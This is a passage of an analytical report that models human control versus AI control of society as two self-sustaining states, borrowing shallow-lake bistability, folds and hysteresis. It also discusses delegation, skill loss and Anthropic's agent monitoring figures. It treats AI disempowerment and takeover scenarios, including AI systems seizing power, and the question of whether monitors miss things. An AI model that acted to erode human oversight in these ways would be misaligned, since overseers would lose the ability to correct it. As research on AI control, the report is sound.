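# Human control and AI control as alternative stable states: two-state models, folds and hysteresis

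## Stable states, folds and hysteresis

A system has alternative stable states when it can settle into two or more lasting conditions under the same outside circumstances. Which one it settles into depends on its past. Ecologists developed much of the theory for lakes, pastures and fisheries. Some writers on AI risk apply the idea to society. In their account, people could keep making the important decisions, or AI systems could come to make them. Each arrangement would tend to sustain itself, with a tipping point between them.

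Taken mathematically, the claim that human control and AI control are alternative stable states is stronger than the claim that AI systems will gradually make more decisions. It requires an equation of a particular shape, which most equations do not have. A shallow lake is the usual example of a system described by such an equation.

### A ball in a landscape

A *state variable* is the quantity whose change over time a model describes, such as the amount of algae in a lake. Its possible values can be pictured as points along a line with hills and valleys above it, and its present value as a ball that rolls downhill. A value where the ground is level is an *equilibrium*, because a ball resting there stays put. An equilibrium at the bottom of a valley is *stable*, and is called a *stable state* or *attractor*, because the ball rolls back after a small push. On a hilltop the equilibrium is unstable,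 because the smallest push sends the ball away for good.

A valley's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which the ball ends in that valley. The hilltop between two valleys is the *unstable threshold*. A system with two valleys under the same outside conditions is *bistable*. With two state variables, the landscape becomes a surface and the boundary between the basins becomes a curve, the *separatrix*.

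The ball can change valleys in two ways (Beisner et al., 2003). Something can push it over the hill, or the landscape can change until the valley under the ball disappears. The second way needs a *slow driver*, an outside condition that changes slowly compared with the state variable and shifts its equilibria. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003), in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, require the driver to be external to the system, or slow enough that a modeller can treat it as external. Only the relative speed matters. The vegetation of the Sahara may have taken a century to collapse some 5,000 years ago, but the change in the Earth's orbit that drove the collapse was much slower.

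The same quantity can be a driver in one model and a state variable in another. Fishing pressure is a driver if fleets catch at a rate that doesn't depend on the fish stock. If fleets respond quickly to the stock, Beisner et al. would make fishing pressure a second state variable.

An equation does the work of the landscape by giving the rate of change, dx/dt, for every value of x. The simplest useful one is

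dx/dt = a − bx

In a simple lake model, a substance flows in at a constant rate a, and a fixed fraction b of the amount present, x, is lost per unit of time. The rate of change of x is then a − bx, which is zero at x = a/b. Below this equilibrium inflow exceeds loss and x rises, and above it x falls. The lake therefore has one stable state, which shifts smoothly as a changes. A model with two stable states needs a rate of change that is zero at three values of x (stable, unstable, stable), but a − bx is a straight line and is zero at only one.

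### Where the idea came from

Richard Lewontin made this point about nonlinearity in 1969, when he wrote that in a nonlinear system "there may be multiple stable points with all species present" (quoted in Beisner et al.). Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, introduced the phrase "domain of attraction" for what this report calls a basin, and collected cases from nature. Fleets on the Great Lakes had fished lake sturgeon, Lake Erie's herring and Lake Huron's whitefish until the catches collapsed, and none of the populations showed any sign of recovery after fishing eased. Holling conceded that this was to be expected of sturgeon, which grow slowly and mature late. Noy-Meir (1975), in *Stability of Grazing Systems*, modelled the change in vegetation as its growth minus what the animals eat. When he plotted growth and consumption against the quantity of plants,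 the two curves could cross three times, giving a lush steady state, a bare one and a "turning point" between them. He illustrated this with a ball in a container with two hollows, and used stocking rate as the driver. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, credit the general idea to theoretical work by Holling and by May (1977), in *Thresholds and breakpoints in ecosystems with a multiplicity of stable states*. Beisner et al. cite May for the version in which a changing environment moves the system from one state to the other.

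### The shallow lake

Most shallow lakes start out clear, with plants growing on the bottom. As fertiliser and sewage add nutrients, a lake seems to change little for years, then turns murky with algae and loses most of its plants. Cutting nutrients back to the level at which the water turned murky often fails to clear it.

Scheffer and colleagues use feedbacks to explain why both the clear and the dark state of a lake persist. Plants take nutrients out of the water, hold the sediment down, and shelter the water fleas that graze on algae. This keeps the water clear, which lets light reach the plants. Without the plants, fish eat the unprotected water fleas and stir up mud as they search the bottom for food, so the water stays dark and the plants cannot return.

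Their minimal model adds one term to the straight-line equation:

dx/dt = a − bx + r · x^p / (x^p + h^p)

Here x is the nutrient held in floating algae, which make the water turbid. The driver a is the nutrient load from outside, b is the rate at which the lake loses nutrients, and r is the strength of recycling within the lake. The fraction at the end rises along an S-shaped curve from near zero when x is well below h to near one when x is well above it, and a larger p makes the rise steeper. Recycling is therefore weak in a clear lake and strong in a turbid one.

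The equation can have two stable states only if the recycling term, at its steepest, rises faster with x than the loss term does. This means the maximum of r·f′(x) must exceed b, where f is the switch, so positive feedback alone is not enough. With r = 1, h = 1 and p = 2, the maximum is 3√3/8, or about 0.65, and b must be smaller than this.

Take b = 0.52. (The numbers make the arithmetic easy and describe no particular lake.) Setting dx/dt to zero gives the load that would hold the lake at any chosen x:

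a = 0.52x − x²/(1 + x²)

Solving for x at several loads gives the following equilibria.

| Load a | Clear state | Unstable threshold | Turbid state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | – | – |
| 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 1.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 1.31 |
| 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 1.42 |
| 0.08 | – | – | 1.47 |

With load on the horizontal axis and x on the vertical axis, these equilibria form an S-shaped curve. The lower arm, the clear lake, rises gently with load until a = 0.0735. There the curve bends back toward lower loads and continues upward, and this middle stretch is the unstable threshold. At a = 0.0196 the curve bends again and becomes the upper arm, the turbid lake. Each bend is a *fold*, or saddle-node bifurcation. It occurs at a driver value where a stable state and an unstable threshold meet and both vanish.

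As the load rises slowly from 0.01, the water gets a little cloudier, and x has reached only 0.31 at the first fold. After the next small increase, no clear-water state remains, and x climbs to about 1.44. If the authorities immediately bring the load back to 0.07, the lake stays turbid, with x at 1.42, and it is still turbid at a load of 0.03. The turbid state disappears only when the load falls below 0.0196, about a quarter of the level at which the lake tipped, and x then drops from 0.96 to 0.04.

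This dependence on the past is called *hysteresis*. The *hysteresis loop* is the range of driver values in which it occurs, here 0.0196 to 0.0735, and its width is the distance between the outward and return folds.

The middle columns of the table show that between loads of 0.03 and 0.07 the clear state moves by 0.17, while its distance from the threshold shrinks from 0.68 to 0.16. A storm that suddenly added 0.2 to x would do no lasting harm at a load of 0.05 but would tip the lake at 0.07. Scheffer and colleagues use Holling's word *resilience* for the size of the basin, and they stress that resilience can shrink while the state hardly changes. People then blame the storm for the collapse and overlook the earlier loss of resilience.

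By the same arithmetic, clearing the lake requires lowering x by more than 1.0 at a load of 0.07, but by only a little over 0.4 at a load of 0.03. This fits the whole-lake experiments, from which Scheffer and colleagues report that temporarily removing most of the fish can return a lake to a lasting clear state if the nutrient level is not too high.

Their best-known record of a full loop comes from Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands. Its underwater meadows of stonewort, a plant-like alga, collapsed in the late 1960s and early 1970s as phosphorus rose. They returned in the 1990s, after a long reduction in phosphorus inputs, at phosphorus levels well below the levels at which they had collapsed.

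### Steep responses, thresholds, bistability and irreversibility

People often use "tipping point" for four different properties without distinguishing them. Changing only the number b in the lake equation can produce three of them, and Noy-Meir's pasture model has the fourth.

With b = 0.7, the lake loses nutrients faster and has only one equilibrium at each load. Around x = 0.58, that equilibrium is about fourteen times as sensitive to the load as it is in very clean water. This would look like a sudden shift on a graph of turbidity over the years. The response is steep but has no hysteresis loop, so the lake retraces its path when the load is brought back down.

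A *threshold* in the everyday sense is a driver value at which the behaviour of the system changes in kind, and it need not involve two stable states. In Noy-Meir's simplest case, vegetation grows at the rate gV(1 − V/Vmax), where V is its quantity and g its growth rate, and each of H animals eats at the rate cV. The equilibrium with plants is V = Vmax(1 − cH/g), which declines steadily as the herd grows and reaches zero at H = g/c. There it meets the equilibrium without plants, and the two exchange stability without vanishing, which is called a *transcritical bifurcation*. A herd larger than g/c leaves the pasture bare, but if the herd shrinks below g/c while a few plants remain, the vegetation recovers along the same line.

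"Threshold" can be confusing because ecologists also use it for the hilltop between two basins, which is a value of the state, not of the driver. Petraitis and Hoffman (2010), in *Multiple stable states and relationship between thresholds*, tried to clarify the different meanings. They built a linear competition model that shows thresholds and something like hysteresis, and a grazing model with several stable states but no threshold in the underlying processes. So neither thresholds nor multiple stable states guarantee the other. Because the distinction matters in practice, Walker and Meyers (2004), in *Thresholds in Ecological and Social–Ecological Systems*, compiled a database of regime shifts, partly to separate systems with alternate attractors from those with only one.

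A lake with b = 0.52 and a load of 0.05 is *bistable*, because 0.13 and 1.31 are both stable states. Ecologists disagree about whether bistability always comes with hysteresis. Scheffer and Carpenter treat hysteresis as the mark of alternative states, while Beisner et al. argue that a system may return along the same path it left by. The dispute looks smaller in the lake equation, where a clear lake retraces its path if the load rises from 0.03 to 0.07 and falls again, even though a turbid state is available the whole time. Hysteresis appears only if the load crosses a fold or something pushes the lake over the threshold. A smooth return therefore doesn't show that the lake has only one stable state.

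A hysteresis loop *closes* if reversing the driver within its possible range restores the first state. If the loop does not close, the change is *irreversible*. This happens in the lake model when b is lowered to 0.48. The outward fold is then at a load of about 0.062, but the return fold is below zero, and the load cannot be negative. Even at zero load, the equation still has a stable turbid state at x = 1.33. *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change* (Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock, 1999) similarly classifies lakes as reversible, hysteretic or irreversible, according to how they respond to a cut in phosphorus alone. An irreversible lake may still recover by other means. With b = 0.48 and zero load, a one-time intervention that brought x below 0.75 would let the lake clear by itself.

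### Human control and AI control as the two states

Applying this to society requires defining the two states. The definition used from here on is based on *effective human control*, meaning people's actual ability to change or reverse what AI systems decide. This differs from formal authority. A board has full authority but very little control if it signs every recommendation of an AI system and could neither work out an alternative nor keep the organisation running without the system.

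In the *human-control regime*, effective human control is high, and when people lose some of it, they notice and take it back. In the *AI-control regime*, effective human control is low, and any small gains people make do not last.

The nearest concept in the philosophical literature is disenfranchisement, one of three kinds of disempowerment that Bales (2024) distinguishes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Humanity is disenfranchised to the extent that humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation. The other two kinds are domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, and incapacitation, in which people lose the means to build decent lives for themselves. The AI-control regime need not involve either, and people there might be comfortable and well treated.

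The AI-control regime does not require hostile AI either. Bales writes mainly about takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power, but he notes that the spread of AI might also make the world so complex that people struggle to understand it and to shape what happens, which would be enough to bring about the regime. He also mentions a group of people who use AI to seize power over everyone else. Under the definition used here, that outcome still counts as human control, however bad it is, as long as the group can overrule its machines.

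Bales treats extinction as separate from disenfranchisement but linked to it, since disenfranchisement would remove one safeguard against extinction, and extinction would end all human influence. Another reason to leave extinction out of a hysteresis model is that the model mainly describes how far conditions would have to change for people to regain control, and after extinction nobody would be left to regain it.

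In the two-state model, either regime could persist over some range of outside conditions, and which one did would depend on history. As conditions moved towards the outward fold, human control would look much the same, but smaller and smaller shocks would be enough to end it. The loss might go unnoticed for a while, because effective control is an ability, and people can lose an ability they seldom use without noticing. Afterwards, returning to the conditions of the year before the loss would not restore human control.

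The general picture does not determine how far conditions would have to go back to undo a shift. In the lake model, whether the loop closes depends on whether b is 0.52 or 0.48. Even if both regimes would sustain themselves, the second may or may not be reversible.

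## Which quantities could be the state variable and the slow driver

A lake is comparatively easy to model because phosphorus inflow is clearly the driver, the amount of algae in the water is clearly the state variable, and a chemist can measure both. For human and AI control, there are half a dozen candidates for these roles. Most of them affect one another, and some fit neither role well.

### What each role requires

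The lake equation has the form dx/dt = F(x, a), so the rate of change of the state variable x depends on its own level and on the driver a. A quantity that rises at the same speed whatever its level never settles, so it can't be the state variable of a model with stable states. Two stable states also require a range in which a higher x makes x grow faster, as in the lake.

x also has to be measurable, or nobody could tell which valley the ball is in. It also has to contain everything about the past that matters for the future. In the equation, two lakes with the same x and the same load have the same future, however they got there. If two societies with equal values of x went different ways under equal conditions, x would be missing something that affects the outcome.

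A driver has to be external, and it has to be slow compared with the state's *return time*, the time a small disturbance takes to shrink to about a third of its size. In the lake with b = 0.52 and a load of 0.03, the return time is about 2.6 time units, so a load that takes hundreds of units to double counts as slow. For questions about hysteresis, it also helps if people can reverse the driver, because the width of the loop is useful for deciding what to do only if they can move the driver in both directions.

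### Delegation share

The *delegation share* is the fraction of tasks or decisions that people hand to AI systems. It can rise or fall, and its current level plausibly affects how it changes, since people who have delegated a task for years may lose the practice they would need to take it back.

The most detailed recent figures cover only one company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers track how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies allocate computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. "Leads" is the fifth of six levels on a scale from the research institute Epoch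 AI, and means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work was at this level or the one below it, where AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. None was at the top level, where AI works without any human involvement.

Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. The index counts only work above a cut-off, which can make a gradual change look abrupt. If a lot of work sits just below the line between "collaborates" and "leads", a small improvement in the models moves much of it across at once. The rise from under 1% to 26% is therefore compatible with the steep but reversible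 response of the lake with b = 0.7, and is not evidence that delegation reinforces itself.

Any such measure depends on what researchers count. In a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, a reader objects that the fraction of work done by AIs ignores how AI changes what work a company does. If people at a firm do 100 analyses a month and AI agents add another 100 that nobody would have bothered with before, the delegation share rises from zero to 50%, although people have not given up any tasks. A count of decisions also gives an agent's choice of which file to open the same weight as a board's choice of which product to release, so almost any company with busy agents would score close to 100%.

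Anthropic's second measure covers the public's use of its models. The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index distinguishes conversations in which users hand over a whole task from those in which they work on it with Claude. The collaborative conversations had risen to just over half of the total on Claude.ai, the company's consumer service. So the delegation share of a large group of users can fall while the models improve, although a change in who uses the service could also lower it.

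Surveys of firms measure AI adoption, which is weaker than delegation. The US Census Bureau, for example, asks businesses whether they use AI. A firm that drafts emails with a chatbot and a firm that lets an AI system approve loans would both answer yes, so the percentage answering yes is only a rough upper limit on the share of firms that delegate anything important.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that suits the two-state model better. Its fourteen metrics for AI developers include the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, which it suggests companies could report confidentially to governments. Counting only high-stakes decisions avoids the problem of trivial ones, but somebody has to list which decisions count, and that list will change as AI spreads.

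### Human skill

Most published models that bear on the two-state idea use skill as a state variable because it declines without practice and recovers with it, and because researchers can measure it by having people do a task without AI.

Human skill has two weaknesses as a stand-in for control. First, a country may have plenty of competent accountants, none of whom has the authority or the time to check what an AI system does with the tax records. Second, skill responds to expectations. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals who expect AI to take over a task invest less in learning it, before any automation has happened. If that's right, the skill of the next generation of radiologists depends on what students believe today about the AI of ten years from now, and neither today's skill nor today's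 delegation share measures those beliefs.

If skill belongs in the model at all, it should be a second, slower state variable and not the slow driver. Skill does change slowly, since training an expert takes years while a company can hand over a task in an afternoon. But a slow driver should be external to the system, and skill is hardly external, because delegation is one of the things that lowers it.

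### Effective human control

Effective human control is the obvious state variable, since the two regimes differ in it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) does something similar, representing effective human agency as a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means no meaningful agency and 1 means strong effective human influence. The paper notes that the interval is "an orientation, not a calibrated scale", and that it leaves open how influence is distributed among people and which decisions they can still contest.

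Without calibration, an equation for this number means little. Nobody can say whether a move from 0.8 to 0.7 is as large as one from 0.3 to 0.2, and relabelling the scale would change the shape of F. Relabelling would not change how many stable states there are, so a claim that society is bistable could still hold on an uncalibrated scale, but claims about how fast control is eroding or how far society is from the threshold need a calibrated one.

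Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish the level of agency from the probability of avoiding its permanent loss. In the landscape picture, the level is the position of the ball, while the probability depends on the basins and on future shocks. A society could have a low level of agency for a few years, for instance during a war, and still be in the basin of the human-control regime. Measuring only the level would not distinguish that society from one that is stuck at a low level.

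The harder part of the measurement is separating effective from formal control. Formal control leaves records, such as laws, signatures and organisation charts. Sienicki and Sienicki note that formal authority could persist after effective influence has gone, and the records would then show no change. For AI research, Chan and colleagues similarly distinguish *oversight capacity*, the ability to understand the process and intervene in it, from the oversight that people actually achieve, because a company may have the staff and the tools and still skip the checks to save money. They call the difference between the oversight achieved and *oversight demand*, the amount the process needs, the oversight gap. So control can erode if people lose the ability to oversee the process, if they stop using that ability, or if the process comes to need more oversight than they achieve.

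Anthropic's figures on its own agents illustrate how much depends on the definition. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. According to Mint, an automated monitor checked every action before execution. It covered more than a billion decisions that month, and the company's systems blocked about 21,000 of them, or one in 47,000. A second system reviewed activity afterwards, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and passed about 50 a week to people. Business Today puts the flagged share at one to two per thousand transcripts, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and one human review for every one to two million.

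These figures give 100% control if control means that a check precedes every action, and close to zero if only the transcripts that a person reads count. Neither number measures effective control well. People designed the monitors and can change them, so they influence far more than the 50 cases. But the low rate of blocked decisions could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things.

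Effective control is an ability, so measuring it means putting people in situations where they need it. An organisation could plant faulty recommendations among the good ones and record how many its staff catch, or switch an AI system off for a week and see whether the work continues. Chan and colleagues propose retrospectives on what reviewers caught and missed, and rate these as the most laborious of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies. That effort matters for the two-state model because the easier measures follow formal control and would be the last to show a loss of effective control.

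One indirect sign that people are still reviewing work is that their review slows it down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic as Claude generates more code. This bottleneck also gives the company a reason to review less. If it disappeared, an outsider would need to know whether reviewers had got faster or had stopped reading the code.

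Kulveit and colleagues would object that even a perfect test of this kind captures only explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. People also have implicit influence because economies and states need their work. A government that depends on its citizens' labour and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, whether or not anyone votes. If AI replaced that labour, this influence would vanish even if no human decision were overruled. The best available proxy for it is probably labour's share of income, which Kulveit and colleagues say has been stable at about 60% of US GDP for over a century. The share is clearly defined and has long records, but it misses the influence people have as owners of capital. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which it falls towards zero while people remain rich.

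### AI capability

Most people think of AI capability as the driver, because handing decisions to AI systems becomes more attractive as they improve. The best-known measure comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR originally estimated a doubling time of 7 months, but that for models released in 2024 and 2025 the doubling time is about 3.5 months, or roughly a tenfold increase per year.

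The measure is close to its upper limit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that other evaluations meant to stay challenging for years are saturating within months. A driver whose measure saturates every year or so is awkward to use in a model where the fold happens at one particular value of the driver.

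Time horizons also measure what a model can do in tests. They don't measure how useful it is to a hospital or a ministry, which is what would move the equilibrium. Capability is also hard to reverse, since a published model stays published. If capability is the driver, the fold that leads back to human control may exist in the equation but be impossible to reach.

### The cost of delegation

People delegate work to AI when that costs less than doing it themselves, allowing for quality. The cost of delegation includes the price of running the AI, the cost of checking its output, the expected cost of its mistakes, and whatever the law adds in liability, taxes or required reviews. The total is hard to measure because firms seldom record what they spend on checking.

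The legal part of the relative cost of delegation behaves as a slow driver should. Legislatures set it from outside the firm, change it over years, and can raise it again after lowering it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human labour comes with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI systems have few equivalent costs. Governments therefore already influence the relative cost of delegation, even where they have no policy on AI. The price of running AI is less external because it depends on capability and on how many customers share the development costs. The cost of checking is part of the system itself, because checking becomes more expensive for a firm whose staff have lost the relevant skill.

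### Compute

Compute can be either the state variable or the slow driver, but as a state variable it has to be measured by who directs its use, not by who legally owns it. A company may own every chip in a data centre while its AI agents decide which experiments run on them. AI systems own essentially none of the world's compute, and this could remain true indefinitely, although Kulveit and colleagues mention the possibility that some AI systems might in effect own themselves. The share of compute that AI systems direct, however, might already be noticeable inside some laboratories. Ownership and direction differ in the same way as formal and effective control.

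The published figures come closer to measuring who owns compute and what it is used for than who directs it. A May 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the institute's publications, is "Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)", which concerns the companies that use compute. By Anthropic's figures, safety work received about 6% of the compute that the company used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. Neither percentage is the fraction of compute that AI systems direct. A company could in principle report that fraction, because Anthropic must have some way of telling which research is AI-driven to calculate the second percentage.

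Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how their compute is distributed and, separately, that they list what their AI systems have permission to do. Together, these records would give a fair estimate of AI-directed compute. For now, outsiders depend on what companies choose to release. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

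The total stock of compute looks like a better driver than capability, because companies need years to build data centres and chip factories, and governments can count chips and restrict their sale. But the stock of compute explains only part of model capability, and lately the two have tracked each other less closely.

### When the driver is faster than the state

The fold diagram for the lake shows where x would settle if the nutrient load stayed constant. Ecologists can use it because lakes respond within a few seasons, while nutrient loads change over decades. If capability is the driver and institutions are the state, the state may instead change more slowly than the driver. Chan and colleagues observe that understanding a new technology and developing a response already takes years, and that human and institutional responses may not speed up along with AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities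 progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the institute's index of benchmark results grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a state x moves towards its equilibrium a at a speed proportional to the distance, so that dx/dt = (a − x)/T, where T is the return time. Suppose also that a grows exponentially and doubles every D months. After a while x grows at the same rate as a but stays below it, at a constant fraction

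x/a = 1 / (1 + 0.693 · T/D)

(0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.) The next table gives this fraction for three return times and three doubling times. The return times are examples, because nobody has measured them for institutions.

| Return time of the state | Driver doubles in 10 years | Driver doubles in 7 months | Driver doubles in 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 98% | 77% | 63% |
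| 1 year | 94% | 46% | 30% |
| 3 years | 83% | 22% | 12% |

The frozen diagram is fairly accurate even for an institution that needs a year to adjust, if the driver doubles every ten years. But if the driver doubles every 3.5 months, the same institution is at 30% of the value the diagram gives for today's conditions, and a slower one is at 12%.

These percentages assume that the equilibrium is proportional to the time horizon. If it instead rises by an equal step with each doubling, so that going from one hour to two matters as much as going from eight to sixteen, it climbs in a straight line over time and the state trails it by exactly T, whatever the doubling time. An institution with a return time of three years would then be adapted to the AI of three years earlier, and at 3.5 months per doubling the horizon grows more than a thousandfold in that time. The driver's speed therefore depends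 on the units in which it affects the state, and nobody knows these units for capability.

When the driver changes faster than the state, the system can cross a fold without tipping if the driver reverses soon enough. For example, the clear lake with b = 0.52 has x = 0.24 at a load of 0.07. If the load suddenly rises to 0.10, past the outward fold, the turbid state is the only equilibrium at the new load. But x needs about six units of time to climb to 0.40, the threshold for a load of 0.07. If the authorities bring the load back to 0.07 within that time, the lake clears by itself.

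The interval is easy to waste because the lake looks nearly healthy throughout. By analogy, a society might pass the point at which the human-control regime ceases to exist while its courts, ministries and firms still worked much as before, and an observer who mistook the slow decline for stability would see no reason to act. The return time also lengthens as a stable state approaches its fold, in the lake from 2.6 units at a load of 0.03 to about 10 units at 0.07. A driver that was slow enough for the diagram to apply at the start may therefore be too fast near the fold, where the diagram matters most.

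In the extreme case, the driver runs through its whole range before the state moves at all. The outward fold then matters less than the basins at the driver's final value. If both regimes are still stable under very capable AI, the outcome depends on which side of the threshold society starts from, and therefore on how much skill and institutional capacity people have kept by then. If only the AI-control regime is stable, human control will eventually be lost in the model, and only the speed of the loss is undetermined.

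Some things on the human side change quickly, though. At Anthropic, the share of research that Claude leads went from under 1% to 26% in half a year, which is faster than the time horizon has been doubling. Delegation inside a software company might track capability closely enough for the frozen diagram to work, but the law that governs such companies would not. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that because AI can scale so quickly, small changes in incentives or regulation may have large, path-dependent effects. The paper proposes this as a research agenda and does not measure how strong the path dependence is.

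### When the state moves the driver

Capability is also a flawed driver because it depends partly on how much people have delegated, since AI systems now do part of the research that makes AI systems better. That dependence makes capability a second state variable, like fishing pressure when the fleet responds to the fish stock.

The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for about eleven weeks, interviewed employees and reviewed internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, is due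 to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

If the old rate of progress is 1, the new rate is 2, and AI contributes 0.8 of the increase. If Anthropic took all AI out of its research, progress would fall from 2 to 1.2 on these numbers, so about 40% of the present rate depends on delegation. The uncertainty is large. METR's estimates of the acceleration run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and the estimate is 1.4 when the comparison includes models from all developers. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in each case, the share of progress that depends on delegation is 7% for an estimate of 1.1, 23% for 1.4 and just over half for 2.9.

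Outsiders can't check these estimates well. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, there was some disagreement within METR's team, and Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis.

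Employees' reports are weaker evidence. The Indian Express reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR has been sceptical of such numbers. In its review of the AI research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey because of its sample size, the framing and coarseness of its questions, and earlier findings that people's answers to similar surveys are poorly calibrated.

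Even accurate reports of this kind would leave open how much faster overall progress becomes. In April 2026 Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain the company observed. The article's own guess was that progress doubles when each researcher works about five times as fast. In the two-state model, this disagreement is about how strongly delegation (the state) affects capability (the driver).

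Suppose the link is real but of unknown strength. With x for the delegation share and c for capability, the model needs two equations:

dx/dt = F(x, c)

dc/dt = g(1 + kx)

Here g is the rate at which capability would grow without help from AI, and k is the strength of the help. The right-hand side of the second equation is positive for every x, so capability never stops rising and the pair of equations has no equilibrium. The hills and valleys exist only when c is held fixed. Reclaiming decisions can slow this driver but can't reverse it, because c would still grow at rate g even if people took back all the research they had delegated and x dropped to zero.

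A modeller who wants both capability in the model and stable states can add something that stops capability from growing, such as a fixed supply of compute or a legal limit. The modeller can also choose a smaller system. A hospital that delegates its scheduling has no noticeable effect on the progress of AI, so capability is external to it, just as the size of the fish stock is external to a single fishing boat. An AI developer does affect capability, as a whole fleet affects the stock. Society as a whole lies somewhere between the hospital and the developer, and it moves closer to the developer as AI systems do more of AI research and as income from delegated work pays for more of that research.

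### One number for a whole society

Even with a suitable driver, using a single state variable for society needs some defence. Kulveit and colleagues describe the economy, culture and the state as separate systems that affect one another. People might use state power to protect their economic position, or companies that profit from replacing people might use their wealth to change policy. The delegation share in the economy, x, can represent all three systems only if culture and the state adjust to it quickly. A modeller could then write them as functions of x and drop their equations. This would require laws and habits to adjust much faster than firms do, which seems doubtful.

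An average also doesn't show how control is distributed. Half of all decisions could be delegated because every organisation delegates half, or because banks and armies delegate everything and nobody else delegates anything. In the second society, the people who might take decisions back have no role in decisions at the banks and armies, where control matters most. The index of Sienicki and Sienicki also doesn't show how influence is distributed among persons. A value of 0.5 could describe a population in which everyone has moderate influence, or one in which a small group has nearly all of it. Since rule by a small group can still count as human control, an average over persons could even indicate a loss of control when, by the definition, there is none.

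A single variable also leaves out history. Two insurers might each let AI settle 60% of claims, but one began last year and still has experienced staff, while the other began fifteen years ago and its experienced staff have retired. If prices changed, the first could take the work back within months, and the second would have to train people first. The same delegation share under the same conditions leads to different futures, so the share alone fails the requirement that x contain everything that matters. Adding skill as a second variable fixes this, and the threshold then becomes a separatrix. Society would not tip at one fixed delegation share, because the critical share would be lower for people who had lost more of their skill.

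Finally, if the driver is held constant, a model with one state variable can only move towards an equilibrium and can never turn back. It therefore excludes cycles in which people delegate too much, suffer a scandal, reclaim the work and then slowly delegate again. That exclusion is hard to accept, because a company's outsourcing can follow a similar pattern over twenty years.

These losses are tolerable if the model covers one kind of decision in one kind of organisation, over a period short enough for skills not to change much. The delegation share is then the best state variable, because people can count it and see it fall as well as rise. The best driver is the cost of delegation, counting only the part that the law or a distant supplier sets. The modeller then infers effective human control from the delegation share and the reclaim rate, which is the speed at which people take delegated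 decisions back. Capability affects the model by changing the cost, and the model is trustworthy only while that change is slow.

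## Feedbacks that could hold each regime in place

The delegation share can have two stable states only if past delegation causes more delegation or makes work harder to take back, and this effect is strong enough to overcome whatever would otherwise bring the share back down. The equivalent condition in the lake was that recycling, at its steepest, must rise faster than losses.

The feedback can also add an equilibrium only if there is a range in which each additional delegated task has a larger effect than the one before. Suppose people hand over new work at a constant rate a and take back a fraction b of the delegated work x each year. If existing delegation produces new delegation at a rate rx, with r smaller than b, then dx/dt = a − (b − r)x. This is a straight line, so the feedback moves the equilibrium from a/b up to a/(b − r) without adding another. A feedback that starts out strong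 and then levels off can't add one either. *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders* (2026) reaches a similar result for a single AI system in which missed deadlines feed back into the load. It finds that any feedback that grows ever more steeply produces a fold and hysteresis.

A feedback loop that depends on cheap AI stops when AI becomes expensive again. If the loop depends instead on the delegation share itself, it continues and could hold the AI-control regime in place after the conditions that produced it have gone.

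### What holds human control in place

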